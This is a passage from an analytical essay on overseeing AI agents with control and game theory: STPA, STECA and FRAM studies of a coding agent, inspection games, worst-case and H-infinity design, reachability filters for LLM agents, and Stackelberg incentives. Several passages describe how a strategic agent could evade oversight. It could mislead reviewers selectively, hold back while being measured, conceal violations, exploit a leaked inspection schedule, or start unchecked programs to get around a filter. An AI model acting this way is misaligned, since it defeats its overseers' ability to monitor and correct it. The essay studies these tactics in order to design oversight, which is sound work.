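A process can also change its controllers' behaviour without aiming to. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. The paper applies three methods to a generic company reconstructed from public documents.

Their STPA diagram has a safety team, a software engineer and the agent as controllers, with the company's code as the process at the bottom. This puts the agent in the middle, where Leveson's diagram has company management. One unsafe control action was that the safety team shuts the agent down too late, after it has produced something harmful. This could happen because the company's decision procedure is slow or the warning is waiting in a queue.

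Carlucci and colleagues also used STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which checks a description of how an organisation should work for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback. They applied it to the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, along with related documents and laws, and found four control actions with no named person or team to carry them out, including the authority to pause or restrict a deployment. They do not claim that nobody in these companies has that authority. But an outside analyst who wanted to add a second loop would find it hard to say what the process believes about a controller that nobody has identified.

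They found the influence on controllers using their third method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method). FRAM describes a system as a set of connected tasks and examines how ordinary variation in several of them can combine to cause harm, even if no control fails. For example, the agent submits an explanation with its code, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code does what the agent intended rather than judge it independently. As the agent's code and tests accumulate, people and automated checks also come to judge its later work partly against them.

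Both patterns can occur even if the agent has no model of the reviewer and no wish to mislead. An analyst could find both by treating the agent's outputs as actions on the reviewer, so this part of the extension is worth using even for a passive process.

FRAM is less suited to a process that acts strategically. Carlucci and colleagues explain that it attributes variation to people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions, not to deliberate optimisation against the controls. An agent that adapted to evade monitoring would break this assumption. If an agent's explanations are misleading by chance, most of the errors will probably fall on changes that don't matter much, whereas an agent trying to get harmful code approved would save its misleading explanations for that code.

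### A list without a forecast

Drawing the process as a second controller gives the inspector more scenarios to consider, but she can't use it to predict which one the process will choose or to work out how much inspection would stop it. The table for the inspection example would be the same if the process's penalty for being caught were 400 instead of 4.

Suppose that she accepts the table's warning about predictable gaps and decides by lottery in each period whether to inspect. If she inspects with probability 0.1, a violation brings the process an average of

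0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5,

so it violates every time. Her average loss is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1, almost as bad as never inspecting. If she inspects with probability 0.5, a violation brings the process 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5, so it complies and she loses only 0.5. Both lotteries keep the process from knowing when she will come, and nothing in the table favours one over the other.

The extension does not rule out adding the missing numbers to the process's goals, namely how much it gains from a violation and how much it loses if caught. But the analyst would then be calculating the process's best reply to each policy, and would use the list of scenarios only as the set of options the process can choose from.

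Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They don't rank their findings, because estimating likelihood and severity would require operational data that AI companies do not publish. They call the results a candidate set, which someone with access to a company's incident histories and monitoring data could rank. That should work for slow procedures and overloaded reviewers, but it is less promising for a strategic agent, because incident histories only show how the agent behaved under the safeguards of the time. They have the same defect as the 5% in the inspector's records, and a company with perfect data could still rank the scenarios wrongly.

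The natural reply is that the method is meant to find scenarios. Leveson presents STPA as a way to discover problems early in development that people previously noticed only in operation, so that engineers can eliminate or mitigate them. Someone who can easily eliminate a scenario does not need to know how likely it is. For example, a company can rotate its auditors without estimating how persuasive its agent is, and an agency can keep its inspection schedule secret without knowing which firms would exploit it. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, that pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, where the engineers presumably had no opponent.

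I find no fault with this reply where the remedy is cheap.

It is weaker where the remedy itself imposes a large loss. The inspector can eliminate the hazard only by inspecting in every period, which gives her a loss of 1, twice her average loss from inspecting at random with probability 0.5. Random inspection is the better choice if she is right about what the process gains from a violation. If an undetected violation is worth 5 to the process instead of 1, the process gains 0.5 on average by violating under the same inspection probability, and her average loss rises from 0.5 to 5.5.

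## The view that design should assume the worst possible process

The inspector may be unable to find out how much an undetected violation is worth to the process. Worst-case design does not require this information. The designer specifies everything the process could do and looks for the policy whose worst outcome over that whole set is least bad, without considering what the process will probably do or would prefer to do.

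Control engineers have worked this way for decades, mostly on machines. Much of the mathematics comes from the study of pursuit.

### Pursuit and evasion

Around 1950, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, which then worked largely for the US Air Force, were looking for the best way to steer a missile towards an enemy aircraft. For each scheme they proposed, someone could think of a manoeuvre that would defeat it. One of them, Rufus Isaacs, realised that they could not find the best pursuit without also working out the best evasion. MacTutor's online biography *Rufus Philip Isaacs* quotes his recollection of this. His report *Games of Pursuit* (1951) includes a game in which a driver in a large empty car park tries to run down a pedestrian, who is slower than the car but can turn more sharply.

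Games like this, in which two players with opposite aims act continuously on a moving system, are called differential games. Bernhard (2015), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, explains that the main task is to sort the starting positions into capturable ones, from which the pursuer has a strategy that succeeds against any defence, and safe ones, from which the evader has a strategy that succeeds against any pursuit. Mathematicians have proved that in essentially all cases of interest every position is one or the other, and a boundary called the barrier separates the two kinds. This classification does not predict what the players will actually do, since a pedestrian in a safe position can still stumble and a driver with a winning strategy may give up the chase.

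A much simpler game shows how such a guarantee works. A controller has to keep a quantity *x* between −1 and 1. It changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *u* + *w*,

where *u* is the controller's push, of strength at most *U* in either direction, and *w* is the process's push, of strength at most *W*.

Suppose that *U* is at least *W*. The controller can then use the policy *u* = −*Ux*, which pushes back in proportion to the deviation. When *x* reaches 1, the controller pushes down with its full strength *U*, so *x* changes at the rate *w* − *U*. This rate is never positive, so *x* cannot go past 1. The same argument applies at −1, so the controller succeeds from every start inside the limits.

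If *U* is less than *W*, the process can push upwards constantly at full strength, and *x* will rise at a rate of at least *W* − *U* whatever the controller does. With *U* = 1 and *W* = 1.5, a system that starts at 0 leaves the limits within two time units. So the controller can hold *x* within the limits from every starting point inside them if and only if *U* is at least *W*.

The argument holds whether *w* comes from random gusts, a fault that jams a valve open, or a series of pushes that someone has worked out after reading the controller's policy. Whatever a strategic process expects the controller to do, it can only choose pushes between −*W* and *W*. Bernhard gives a similar general result, called Berkovitz's lemma. Once the controller has settled on a policy, an opponent who reacts to events can do no more harm than the worst schedule drawn up in advance. The designer therefore doesn't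 need a model of the process's beliefs.

A process also cannot earn laxer treatment by pushing gently for years, as it could through good behaviour in the inspection example, because the policy *u* = −*Ux* uses no record of the past.

### Charging the adversary for its influence

The designer may not know *W*, but H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that developed in the 1980s, can work without a fixed limit on the disturbance. *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs* (Başar and Bernhard, 2008) describes the aim as a controller that performs acceptably for a whole family of processes and disturbances. The designer picks a cost function and minimises it under the disturbances that make it largest.

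*Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026) traces the idea to the 1940s, when Bulgakov asked how far bounded inputs could drive a system from its target. Researchers turned this question into a game in the early 1960s, but progress soon stalled because the optimisation problems were too hard. When Zames revived the subject in the 1980s, his version introduced γ, a number that sets the penalty on disturbance and had hardly featured in the earlier work.

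With the same system as before, the cost is now

∫ (*x*² + *u*² − γ²*w*²) d*t*.

The controller tries to minimise this quantity, and an imagined adversary, who chooses *w*, tries to maximise it. Deviations and control effort both increase it, but each unit of *w*² reduces it by γ², so the adversary will push only where the resulting increase outweighs the reduction.

To solve the game, try the guess that the total cost from a starting point *x*, if both sides play as well as they can, is *px*² for some number *p*. If the guess is right, the cost added at each moment must exactly balance the change in *px*²:

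0 = min over *u*, max over *w* of [*x*² + *u*² − γ²*w*² + 2*px*(*u* + *w*)].

The controller's best choice is *u* = −*px* and the adversary's is *w* = *px*/γ². Substituting both leaves 1 − *p*² + *p*²/γ² = 0, so

*p* = γ/√(γ² − 1).

This exists only if γ is greater than 1. At γ = 2, *p* is about 1.155, compared with 1 when there is no adversary, so the controller pushes back about 15% harder. *Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games* (2026) applies the same kind of cost to systems with many variables, where a matrix replaces *p*.

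The limit on γ is 1 because, below that value, the adversary can gain indefinitely by pushing steadily. If it pushes with strength *w*, the controller has to push back just as hard to stop *x* drifting. The controller's penalty is then *w*² per unit of time, while the adversary's is only γ²*w*².

The γ² penalty on disturbances is useful because it leads to a guarantee, even though no real process incurs it. *hinf optimal control dynamic games* (2018), an online derivation based on a book by Başar and Bernhard, sets out this guarantee for systems that move in discrete steps. If the system starts at *x* = 0, the value of the game is zero, so no disturbance can give the adversary a net gain. The total of *x*² + *u*² is therefore at most γ² times the total of *w*², for every possible *w*. A small disturbance can do only a little damage, and the limit on damage grows in proportion to the total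 of *w*².

A designer who sets γ high has assumed an adversary that can't afford much influence. Lowering it gives more protection but makes the controller work harder:

| γ | *p* | Cost of returning from *x* = 1 if nothing disturbs the system | Greatest cost per unit of disturbance, starting from *x* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no adversary | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.155 | 1.01 | 1.75 |
| 1.1 | 2.40 | 1.41 | 1.17 |
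| 1.01 | 7.12 | 3.63 | 1.02 |

The guarantee for γ = 2 allows a cost of up to 4 per unit of disturbance, but the policy's cost in this system is well below that. The policy also adds only 1% to the cost in calm conditions. Near the limit, however, the controller reacts so strongly to small deviations that the cost is high in calm conditions too.

The standard guarantee also depends on starting at the target. Mannini and Rawlings give the adversary a fixed total budget and allow any starting point. They find that the usual policy, which corrects in proportion to the deviation, is best only near the target. Farther from the target, the best policy is more complicated, and the controller has to recalculate it at each step.

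### Reachability and air traffic

In safety work, whether the system can enter a forbidden state often matters more than the total cost. Reachability analysis works backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which an adversary could force the system into one of them within a given time. In the first example, with *U* = 1 and *W* = 1.5, the process gains half a unit of distance per unit of time, so with one time unit left, every starting point more than 0.5 from the centre is unsafe. As the allowed time increases, the unsafe region grows until it covers the whole interval.

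Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, developed a numerical method for computing such regions and tried it on air traffic. A state was forbidden if two aircraft were within five nautical miles of each other. For each pair, they treated one aircraft as a pursuer trying to cause a collision and the other as an evader, then swapped the roles. They took realistic ranges for speed and turn rate from traffic data. The unsafe region around an aircraft extends many miles in front of it but not far behind, because aircraft always move forward.

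They tested the method on about 1,600 examples from the control centre responsible for northern California and Nevada. By their account, it caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. One conflict was between a flight from Anchorage to Los Angeles and a flight from Philadelphia to San Francisco. The air traffic controller had resolved it by telling the Philadelphia flight to descend.

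Presumably none of these pilots wanted a collision, yet treating them all as if they did added almost no false alarms. This is probably because an airliner at cruising height can't turn sharply, so even a malicious pilot would have few options. The result is good evidence that worst-case assumptions can be practical for processes whose range of behaviour is narrow and well known.

### What the adversary knows

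Some guarantees depend on whether the controller or the process sees the other's choice before acting. Suppose that *x* changes at the rate *u* × *w*, where the controller chooses *u* and the process chooses *w*, each either −1 or 1, and that *x* has just reached its upper limit. If the process sees the controller's choice before making its own, it can match the sign, and *x* rises past the limit. If the controller sees the process's choice first, it can take the opposite sign, and *x* falls. If the rate is *u* + *w* instead, the order makes no difference, because the process does most harm by choosing 1 whatever the controller does. Bernhard points out that the order normally makes no difference in pursuit games either, because each player's action affects only that player's own motion.

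Mitchell and colleagues compare several assumptions about what the players know. Making both sides fix their whole plan in advance would be unrealistic, because the controllers of interest react to events. Letting the adversary see everything the controller is going to do would be too pessimistic. Letting both sides see only the current state would probably be most accurate, but it is hard to turn into a solvable equation. Mitchell and colleagues therefore let the adversary see the current state and the controller's current action, but not its future ones. If this assumption is wrong, it makes the unsafe region too large rather than too small. Carnegie Mellon University's Intent Lab describes the adversary's advantage as small, and *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still uses the same assumption.

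Hiding the controller's future actions from the adversary does not rule out a process that has learned the controller's policy, provided the policy involves no chance. A process that knows such a policy and can see the state can work out the future actions for itself, so it would gain nothing from a list of them. If the policy is random, the list can help. Suppose the inspector draws up her rota by tossing a coin for each period, and the rota leaks. The process then violates only in the periods without an inspection, and her average loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5, instead of the 0.5 it would have been had the rota stayed secret. A leak would make no difference under constant inspection, because anyone who knows that policy already knows the rota.

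### The worst case in the inspection example

Suppose that the inspector inspects with probability *p* and judges each value of *p* by the most she could lose. If the process complies, her expected loss is *p*. If it violates, her expected loss is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 10 = 10 − 9*p*,

which is never less than *p*. The largest loss is therefore 10 if she never inspects, 5.5 if she tosses a coin, and 1 if she always inspects. The worst-case answer is to inspect in every period, at a loss of 1.

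She can announce this policy to everyone. She also doesn't need to know whether an undetected violation is worth 1 or 5 to the process, or whether the process is passive or strategic, because she loses exactly 1 in every case.

The calculation replaces the process's real payoffs with the opposite of the inspector's. The process in the table loses 4 if it is caught, so it would comply under constant inspection, and the inspector would lose 1 every period on inspections that find nothing. The process assumed in the calculation would violate anyway, because its payoff is her loss. Raising the penalty from 4 to 400 would therefore not change the recommendation. The inspector also could not use this method to find out whether committing to fewer inspections would deter violations.

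### Knowing what the process can do

The guarantee covers only the actions listed for the process, and small changes to the list can reverse the advice. Suppose each violation uses up a component that takes 20 periods to replace, so the process can violate at most once in that time. An inspector who never inspects then loses at most 10 in 20 periods, or 0.5 per period on average, which is half the cost of constant inspection. But if the process finds a second supplier for the component, it can violate in every period, and the inspector will lose 10 each time.

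Constant inspection has its own assumption, which is that an inspection always catches a violation. Suppose that the process learns to conceal violations and succeeds with probability *q*. An inspector who always inspects now faces a loss of up to

1 + 10*q*,

which is 4 if concealment works three times in ten. If it works more than nine times in ten, constant inspection can lose more than never inspecting, because the inspector pays for visits that rarely prevent anything. The worst-case advice then flips from always inspecting to never inspecting. The original calculation contained no mistake, but it was about a less capable process.

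H-infinity control avoids part of this problem because it does not need a limit on the size of *w*, but it still assumes that the process can interfere only by pushing on *x*. If the process disconnects the controller, then d*x*/d*t* = *w*, and a brief push can leave *x* away from its target permanently. The accumulated error then grows without limit even though the disturbance was small, so the guarantee fails for every γ.

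A designer can try to find the limits by observation, as Mitchell and colleagues did for aircraft. This works less well with a strategic process, which may have a reason to hold back while someone is measuring it. If the process in the first example never pushes harder than 0.8 while being measured, a designer might set *U* at 1 and think that is enough, although *W* is 1.5.

Proponents of the worst-case view can reply that they need to know much less than someone who relies on motives. An engineer can measure how much a valve lets through, or decide which files a program may open. Nobody can measure a motive in this way, and a new manager or a new round of training may change it without any visible change in the process. A designer can also make a claim about capacity true by removing capacity, for instance by fitting a smaller valve. This comparison seems right, but the designer's list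 of capacities can still be incomplete. In the drone wargame, the defenders could list their system's hazards well enough but failed to anticipate about half of the attacks.

### Filters for AI agents

Several groups have applied these methods to AI systems since 2025. The easiest cases involve a physical machine. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025), OpenAI's language model GPT-4o steers a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. A filter uses reachability analysis to check whether the model's instructions are safe over the next several steps. The paper claims a formal safety guarantee for the filter. The language model can remain a black box because the robot can travel only a limited distance in a few steps, whatever instructions the model gives.

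The equivalent of a top speed is less clear for text. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) treats harmful responses as the forbidden states and represents them as regions in a language model's internal numerical states. It then looks for prompts and partial answers from which no available steering would prevent a harmful response. However, the boundary of the forbidden region can come from a classifier trained on examples of harmful text, so the analysis may not protect against kinds of harm that the examples don't cover.

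Reachability is also attractive for agents that take many steps. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues that many existing safeguards check each step separately, and so may detect a harmful outcome only once the system is committed to it. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) adds that most safeguards detect a problem without prescribing what to do next. It proposes a filter with a monitor, a fallback policy and a rule for when to intervene. Ideally, such a filter overrides the agent only when the next action would leave the filter unable to prevent a future failure.

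The closest match to the worst-case view is *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026), which concerns agents that pursue a goal through a series of software tool calls. It treats the language model as the controller and the surrounding software as the process, whereas for the people overseeing the agent, the agent is the process. A filter decides which tool calls to allow. The paper gives a limit on the risk of irreversible harm that holds, at a chosen level of confidence, for every agent that operates within the filter. The tests applied a single filter, built from the logs of a simple scripted agent, to that agent and to three openly available language models.

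The designer can rely on logs here more than the inspector could rely on her records. The designer uses them to find out how the software responds to tool calls, which presumably doesn't depend on what the agent is trying to achieve. So the designer can learn from the past without assuming that the agent will keep behaving as it did.

But the agent must have no way around the filter. If it could use a permitted tool to start a second program that the filter does not check, the limit on risk would not apply to that program's actions. A database that responds differently after an update would also invalidate part of what the overseers had learned from the logs. The overseers therefore need to know the agent's software environment very well, even though they do not need to trust the agent.

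### When no guarantee is available

Even when the set is known, computing the answer may be impossible. Mitchell and colleagues report that the memory and time their method needs grow exponentially with the number of variables. Systems with up to three variables could run interactively, while those with four or five were slow but feasible. Bernhard likewise knows of no practical method for general differential games beyond three or four variables, which are probably too few to describe a company. Games with linear equations and quadratic costs, such as the second example, are an exception. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) surveys ways to reduce these demands but still describes direct computation as intractable for most systems.

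The numerical results are also approximations. Mitchell and colleagues designed their method to be as accurate as possible, not to err on the safe side, so a computed boundary can make the safe region slightly too large. But the method is too cautious about unknown constants, such as an aircraft's exact weight, which it treats as though an adversary could change them from one instant to the next.

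Sometimes no policy offers the guarantee, as when *U* is less than *W* in the first example. This result can be useful, because the designer then knows to strengthen the controller, weaken the process or not run the system. A company that can't guarantee safety for an agent with access to its whole network could look for a guarantee with access to only one machine. But not every controller has these options. A regulator may be unable to close an industry that people depend on, or to get the budget to inspect all of it.

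Suppose that an inspector oversees 100 processes like the one in the example but can make only 30 inspections per period. In the worst case, all 70 uninspected processes violate, and she loses 30 + 700 = 730. Her loss is the same whichever 30 she inspects, even if she picks them at random. Because every uninspected process is assumed to violate, whether or not it has a reason to, the worst case gives her no grounds for first inspecting those with a strong reason to violate.

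## The view that the process should be governed through its incentives

An inspector with 30 inspections for 100 processes need not lose 730 per period if she knows that each process loses 4 when an inspection catches it. She can choose the 30 by lottery and announce that she will do so in every period. Each process then faces an inspection with probability 0.3, so a violation brings it an average of

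0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5,

and it complies. Her loss falls to 30, the cost of the inspections.

Governing a process through its incentives means choosing a policy under which complying serves the process's own goals best. The process can still choose not to comply, so the controller has to be right about what those goals are.

### Local goals and conflicting goals

Control engineers began giving the lower levels of a hierarchy their own goals in the 1960s, mainly to make large plants manageable. Findeisen (1978), in *Hierarchical Control Systems*, credits the idea to Mihajlo Mesarović and his colleagues, who divided a system's overall goal into local goals. A coordinator influences the local units, for example by setting targets or prices, but does not override their decisions. *Theory of hierarchical, multilevel, systems* (Mesarović, Macko and colleagues, 1970) covers the subject at book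 length.

Findeisen's main example is an ammonia plant with three local units. The first keeps methane and carbon monoxide out of the gas it passes on. The second minimises the methane in the fresh gas, and the third minimises the hydrogen and nitrogen lost when the plant vents unreactive gas. All three goals serve ammonia production. Findeisen assumes more generally that when a local unit does better by its own measure, the whole system does better too. The units need a coordinator because they feed one another and share resources, not because any of them gains by harming the plant. Findeisen allows for human decision-makers whose reasoning the coordinator does not know, but these people still try to meet the coordinator's demands.

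In the inspection example, the process gains 1 from a violation and the controller loses 10, so this assumption fails. The theory of active systems does not require it. Burkov and Novikov (2009), in *Active systems theory*, describe the theory as a branch of control theory that takes the human factor into account. Burkov, Goubko and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanisms of Organizational Behavior Control*, explain that employees, unlike machines, set their own goals, choose their own actions, and can forecast what other people will do, including the manager. Employees may also ignore a plan or falsify information if they benefit from doing so. Burkov, Goubko and colleagues add that many management theories nevertheless assume that subordinates try to carry out their orders.

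Burkov and colleagues classify controls by what they change. Institutional control restricts what people can do, incentive control changes what they prefer by attaching rewards and penalties, and informational control changes what they believe. Fitting a smaller valve is institutional control, as is most worst-case design. An inspector who relies on fines uses incentive control, which Burkov and colleagues call softer.

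### Leaders and followers

In their account, a manager differs from a subordinate in having the right to move first by setting the rules. The standard model of this advantage is the Stackelberg game, which the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced in 1934. A leader commits to a policy, and a follower who knows the policy chooses its best reply. The leader works out the follower's best reply to each policy it could announce, then picks the policy that gives it the best result. If the follower has several equally good replies, a cautious leader assumes the follower will choose the one that is worst for the leader.

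Zheng and Başar (1982) trace the use of these games in control theory to papers by Chen and Cruz (1972) and Simaan and Cruz (1973), which extended the model to systems that change over time. In this early work, the leader's plan did not depend on what the follower did. Later researchers studied leaders who observe the follower's actions and respond.

Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981), in *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*, point out that the leader is whoever announces a strategy first. After the announcement, either the leader or the follower may act first, or both may act without seeing the other's action. For example, after an inspector announces a rate of inspection, she and the process still act in each period without seeing what the other has chosen. A road authority that announces a toll lets the drivers act first.

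The mathematician Yuri Germeier developed a similar theory in the Soviet Union. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Game with a hierarchy structure* describes his games. Γ₁ is an ordinary Stackelberg game, in which the leader announces an action. In Γ₂ the leader announces a rule for responding to each action the follower might take. Economists call such a rule an incentive structure, and *A control-theoretic view on incentives* (Luh, Olsder and Ho, 1982) treats it as a problem in control theory. In Γ₃ the follower has a rule for responding to the leader's actions, and the leader announces how it will respond to each possible rule.

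The sequence could continue forever with further rules about rules, but the leader gains nothing from the later games. Each guarantees it the same result as either Γ₂ or Γ₃, and Γ₂ is at least as good for the leader as any other game in the sequence. An analyst who models the process as a second controller also has to decide how many levels of rules to include. If the leader knows the payoffs and can announce a rule, the analyst has no reason to go beyond a rule that responds to the follower's action.

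### The inspection example with and without commitment

Suppose that a process gains *g* from an undetected violation and loses *L* if an inspection catches it. If the inspector inspects with probability *p*, a violation brings the process an average of

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*.

Complying brings 0, so the process violates if this is positive, which means if

*p* < *g*/(*g* + *L*).

With *g* = 1 and *L* = 4, the threshold is 1/5. The inspector can follow a constraint to inspect more than a fifth of the time, unlike the earlier constraint to inspect whenever the process violates.

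If she cannot commit, no pair of definite choices is stable. The process complies if she is certain to inspect, which makes inspecting pointless, and violates if she is certain not to, which makes inspecting worthwhile. The only stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium in which both randomise and neither can do better by changing its own probabilities. The process is willing to randomise only if she inspects exactly 20% of the time. She is willing to randomise only if she expects to lose the same amount whether or not she inspects. She loses 1 by inspecting and, on average, 10 times the violation rate by staying away, so the process must violate 10% of the time, and her expected loss is 1 per period.

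If instead she commits to just over 20%, and the process knows it, the process complies and she loses only about 0.2. The table also shows that if the process can commit first, it can make staying away her best reply by committing to violate at random in just under 10% of periods.

| | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Inspector's loss | Process's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither commits | 20% | 10% | 1 | 0 |
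| Inspector commits first | just over 20% | 0% | about 0.2 | 0 |
| Process commits first | 0% | just under 10% | just under 1 | just under 0.1 |
| Worst-case design | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |

Committing saves the controller 0.8 and leaves the process no worse off. She inspects at almost the same rate either way, so nearly all of the saving comes from the process knowing that she won't change her mind.

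Tougher penalties help the inspector only if she can commit. If the penalty rises from 4 to 400, the threshold falls to 1/401, so an inspector who can commit needs to inspect only about once in 400 periods. Without commitment, she inspects about as often, but the process still violates 10% of the time and she still loses 1. The equilibrium violation rate depends on her costs, not on the penalty, because it must leave her indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

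Which side can commit therefore matters. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) describes a test by Rosenthal, who doubted any equilibrium that would not survive if either player could move first, at least where the rules are flexible. The equilibrium here fails the test because each side would do better by committing first. A company might commit first by building a plant that cannot meet a standard on one day in eleven, leaving the regulator to decide whether daily visits are worthwhile.

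The model has a long history in arms control. *Inspection games*, a chapter in a handbook of game theory, says that the role of leader naturally suits inspectors, who can announce a strategy and commit to it. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) assume that the inspector tells the other party the safeguards procedures in advance. They conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, the other party will keep to the agreed rules.

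### Imperfect inspections and unequal processes

The inspector must inspect more often if inspections can miss violations. Suppose an inspection catches a violation only 70% of the time. The process then responds to a probability of being caught of 0.7*p*, so the inspector has to inspect at least 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, of the time. Her loss is about 0.29. Under worst-case design, the same flaw raised the possible loss from constant inspection to 4. Deterrence fails only if inspections catch fewer than one violation in five, because even constant inspection is then not enough.

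False alarms weaken deterrence by making compliance less attractive. *Inspector Leadership* (2009) uses them to question models in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, since both sides want to avoid them. If an inspection wrongly penalises a compliant process with probability *f*, the threshold becomes

*g*/(*g* + (1 − *f*)*L*).

The threshold rises from 20% to 33% when *f* = 0.5. If every inspection ends in a penalty, the threshold is 100%, because the process loses 4 in an inspected period whether or not it violates, so inspections give it no reason to comply.

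Unlike the worst-case analysis, incentives also give the inspector a reason to treat processes differently. Suppose 20 of her 100 processes gain 5 from an undetected violation instead of 1. Their deterrence threshold is 5/9, or about 56%. If she spreads her 30 inspections evenly, these 20 violate and about 14 of them escape inspection in each period. She then loses 30 on inspections and 140 on undetected violations, or 170 in total. But deterring the 20 takes only 11.1 inspections per period on average, and deterring the other 80 takes 16. She can therefore deter all 100 with about 27 inspections per period if she knows which processes gain more from a violation.

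### Rules that answer the follower

A leader who can see what the follower does may do better by responding to it than by announcing any fixed action. Suppose a factory exceeds an agency's preferred level of production by *v*, and the agency then imposes a charge *u*. The agency wants *v* to be zero, and it also wants *u* to be zero because charges are costly to administer. Its cost is *v*² + *u*². The factory would like to exceed the level by 1, and its cost is (*v* − 1)² + *u*.

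A fixed charge is useless here. The factory pays it whatever it does, so it chooses *v* = 1, and the agency's best fixed charge is zero, which leaves it with a cost of 1. But suppose that the agency announces the rule *u* = 2*v*. The factory's cost is now

(*v* − 1)² + 2*v* = *v*² + 1,

which is smallest at *v* = 0. The factory keeps to the agency's level, pays nothing, and leaves the agency with a cost of 0. The agency could not have done better if it had made both decisions itself. Ho and colleagues call a problem linearly incentive-controllable if a rule of this straight-line kind achieves the leader's best possible result. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012), in *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I*, work through a similar example and mention road tolls and electricity prices as applications.

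The rule depends on knowing what the factory wants. If the factory's ideal is 1.5 instead of 1, it minimises (*v* − 1.5)² + 2*v* and chooses *v* = 0.5. The agency has to charge the factory 1, so the agency's cost is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, which is still less than the 2.25 it would be with no rule.

Overestimating the factory's ambitions can leave the agency worse off than having no rule. If the factory's ideal is only 0.5, the rule leads it to produce 0.5 less than the agency wants in order to collect a rebate of 1. The agency's cost is again 1.25, compared with 0.25 without the rule. For a general ideal *m*, the agency's cost is 5(*m* − 1)² with the rule and *m*² without it. The rule therefore lowers the agency's cost only if *m* is between about 0.69 and 1.81.

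The agency can avoid most of this by paying no rebates and charging more steeply. With a charge of 10*v* for any excess and nothing otherwise, every factory with an ideal between 0 and 5 chooses *v* = 0, so the agency no longer has to know the ideal precisely. But if a factory exceeds the level by 0.5 by accident, the agency must impose a charge of 5, which adds 25 to its own cost.

### Whether the follower believes the announcement

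Ho and colleagues likewise note that a severe penalty may not be a believable threat if imposing it would also harm the leader. The gentler rule has this problem too. Once the factory with an ideal of 1.5 has chosen *v* = 0.5, the agency can reduce its cost from 1.25 to 0.25 by waiving the charge. A factory that expects a waiver will choose 1.5 instead.

The inspector faces a similar temptation. Once the process has decided to comply, each inspection lowers her payoff by 1 and finds nothing, so she would prefer not to inspect. If the process suspects that she won't, her announcement has no effect and they return to the equilibrium in which she loses 1. She therefore needs some way to commit herself, such as a law that fixes the number of inspections, a budget that she cannot spend on anything else, or an outside body that draws the lottery. Because a policy that deters every violation uncovers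 none, these arrangements would look wasteful to an auditor who counted only the violations they uncovered.

The process also has to be able to observe the commitment, and an inspection rate is harder to observe than a single inspection. A process that learns only by counting inspections would need well over a hundred periods to tell a rate of 21% from one of 15% with reasonable confidence, even though only the 21% rate deters it. It would help if the controller published the procedure for the lottery but kept the result secret, since a leaked rota drawn at 21% would raise her loss to 0.21 + 7.9 = 8.11.

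A leader can also announce a new action at each stage instead of committing to a plan for the whole game. Başar, Haurie and Ricci (1985) recall an example by Simaan and Cruz in which leading this way does not necessarily make the leader better off. In the inspection example, a new binding announcement each period would work as well as a permanent one, because no period affects the next. It might not work as well if the process can use one period to prepare for later ones.

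### Whether the leader knows the follower's payoffs

Near the threshold, a small mistake about the process's payoffs can greatly increase the inspector's loss. If she commits to 20.1% and the process gains 1.01 from a violation instead of 1, the true threshold is about 20.2%, so the process violates in every period and she loses about 8.2 instead of 0.2. Encyclopedia of Mathematics states that the problem of finding the leader's best guaranteed result in Γ₁ is not well-posed, which means that small errors in the follower's payoffs can change the answer greatly. Its remedy is to allow for some inaccuracy in the follower's choice of best reply.

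In practice, that means leaving a margin. Inspecting 25% of the time costs only 0.05 more than the minimum and deters any process that gains less than about 1.33. Inspecting half the time deters any process that gains less than 4. An inspector should usually err towards inspecting too much, since unnecessary inspections cost her a little and a failure of deterrence costs a lot. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the process gains 1 and a 10% chance that it gains 5. If she inspects just over 20% of the time, her expected loss is

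0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 8.2 = 1,

which is no better than constant inspection. If she inspects just over 56% of the time, the process complies in either case, and she loses about 0.56. She does not need to know the gain exactly, but she needs an upper limit on it. The higher the limit, the closer her policy comes to constant inspection: at a gain of 36, she has to inspect 90% of the time.

She could also learn the threshold by experiment. In the games that Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes, a leader who plays repeatedly can use the follower's responses to get arbitrarily close to the result the leader could guarantee with full information. The inspector might start with a 50% inspection rate and lower it a little each month until violations begin. This works if the process always gives its best reply for the current period. A process that looks further ahead could keep complying after the rate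 falls below its threshold, until she has almost stopped inspecting, so what she learns is reliable only if the process does not misrepresent its payoffs.

### Whether the process has something to lose

If the process loses nothing when an inspection catches it, *L* is zero and the threshold is 100%. The inspector is then no better off than under worst-case design, so she needs to find something the process values that she can take away.

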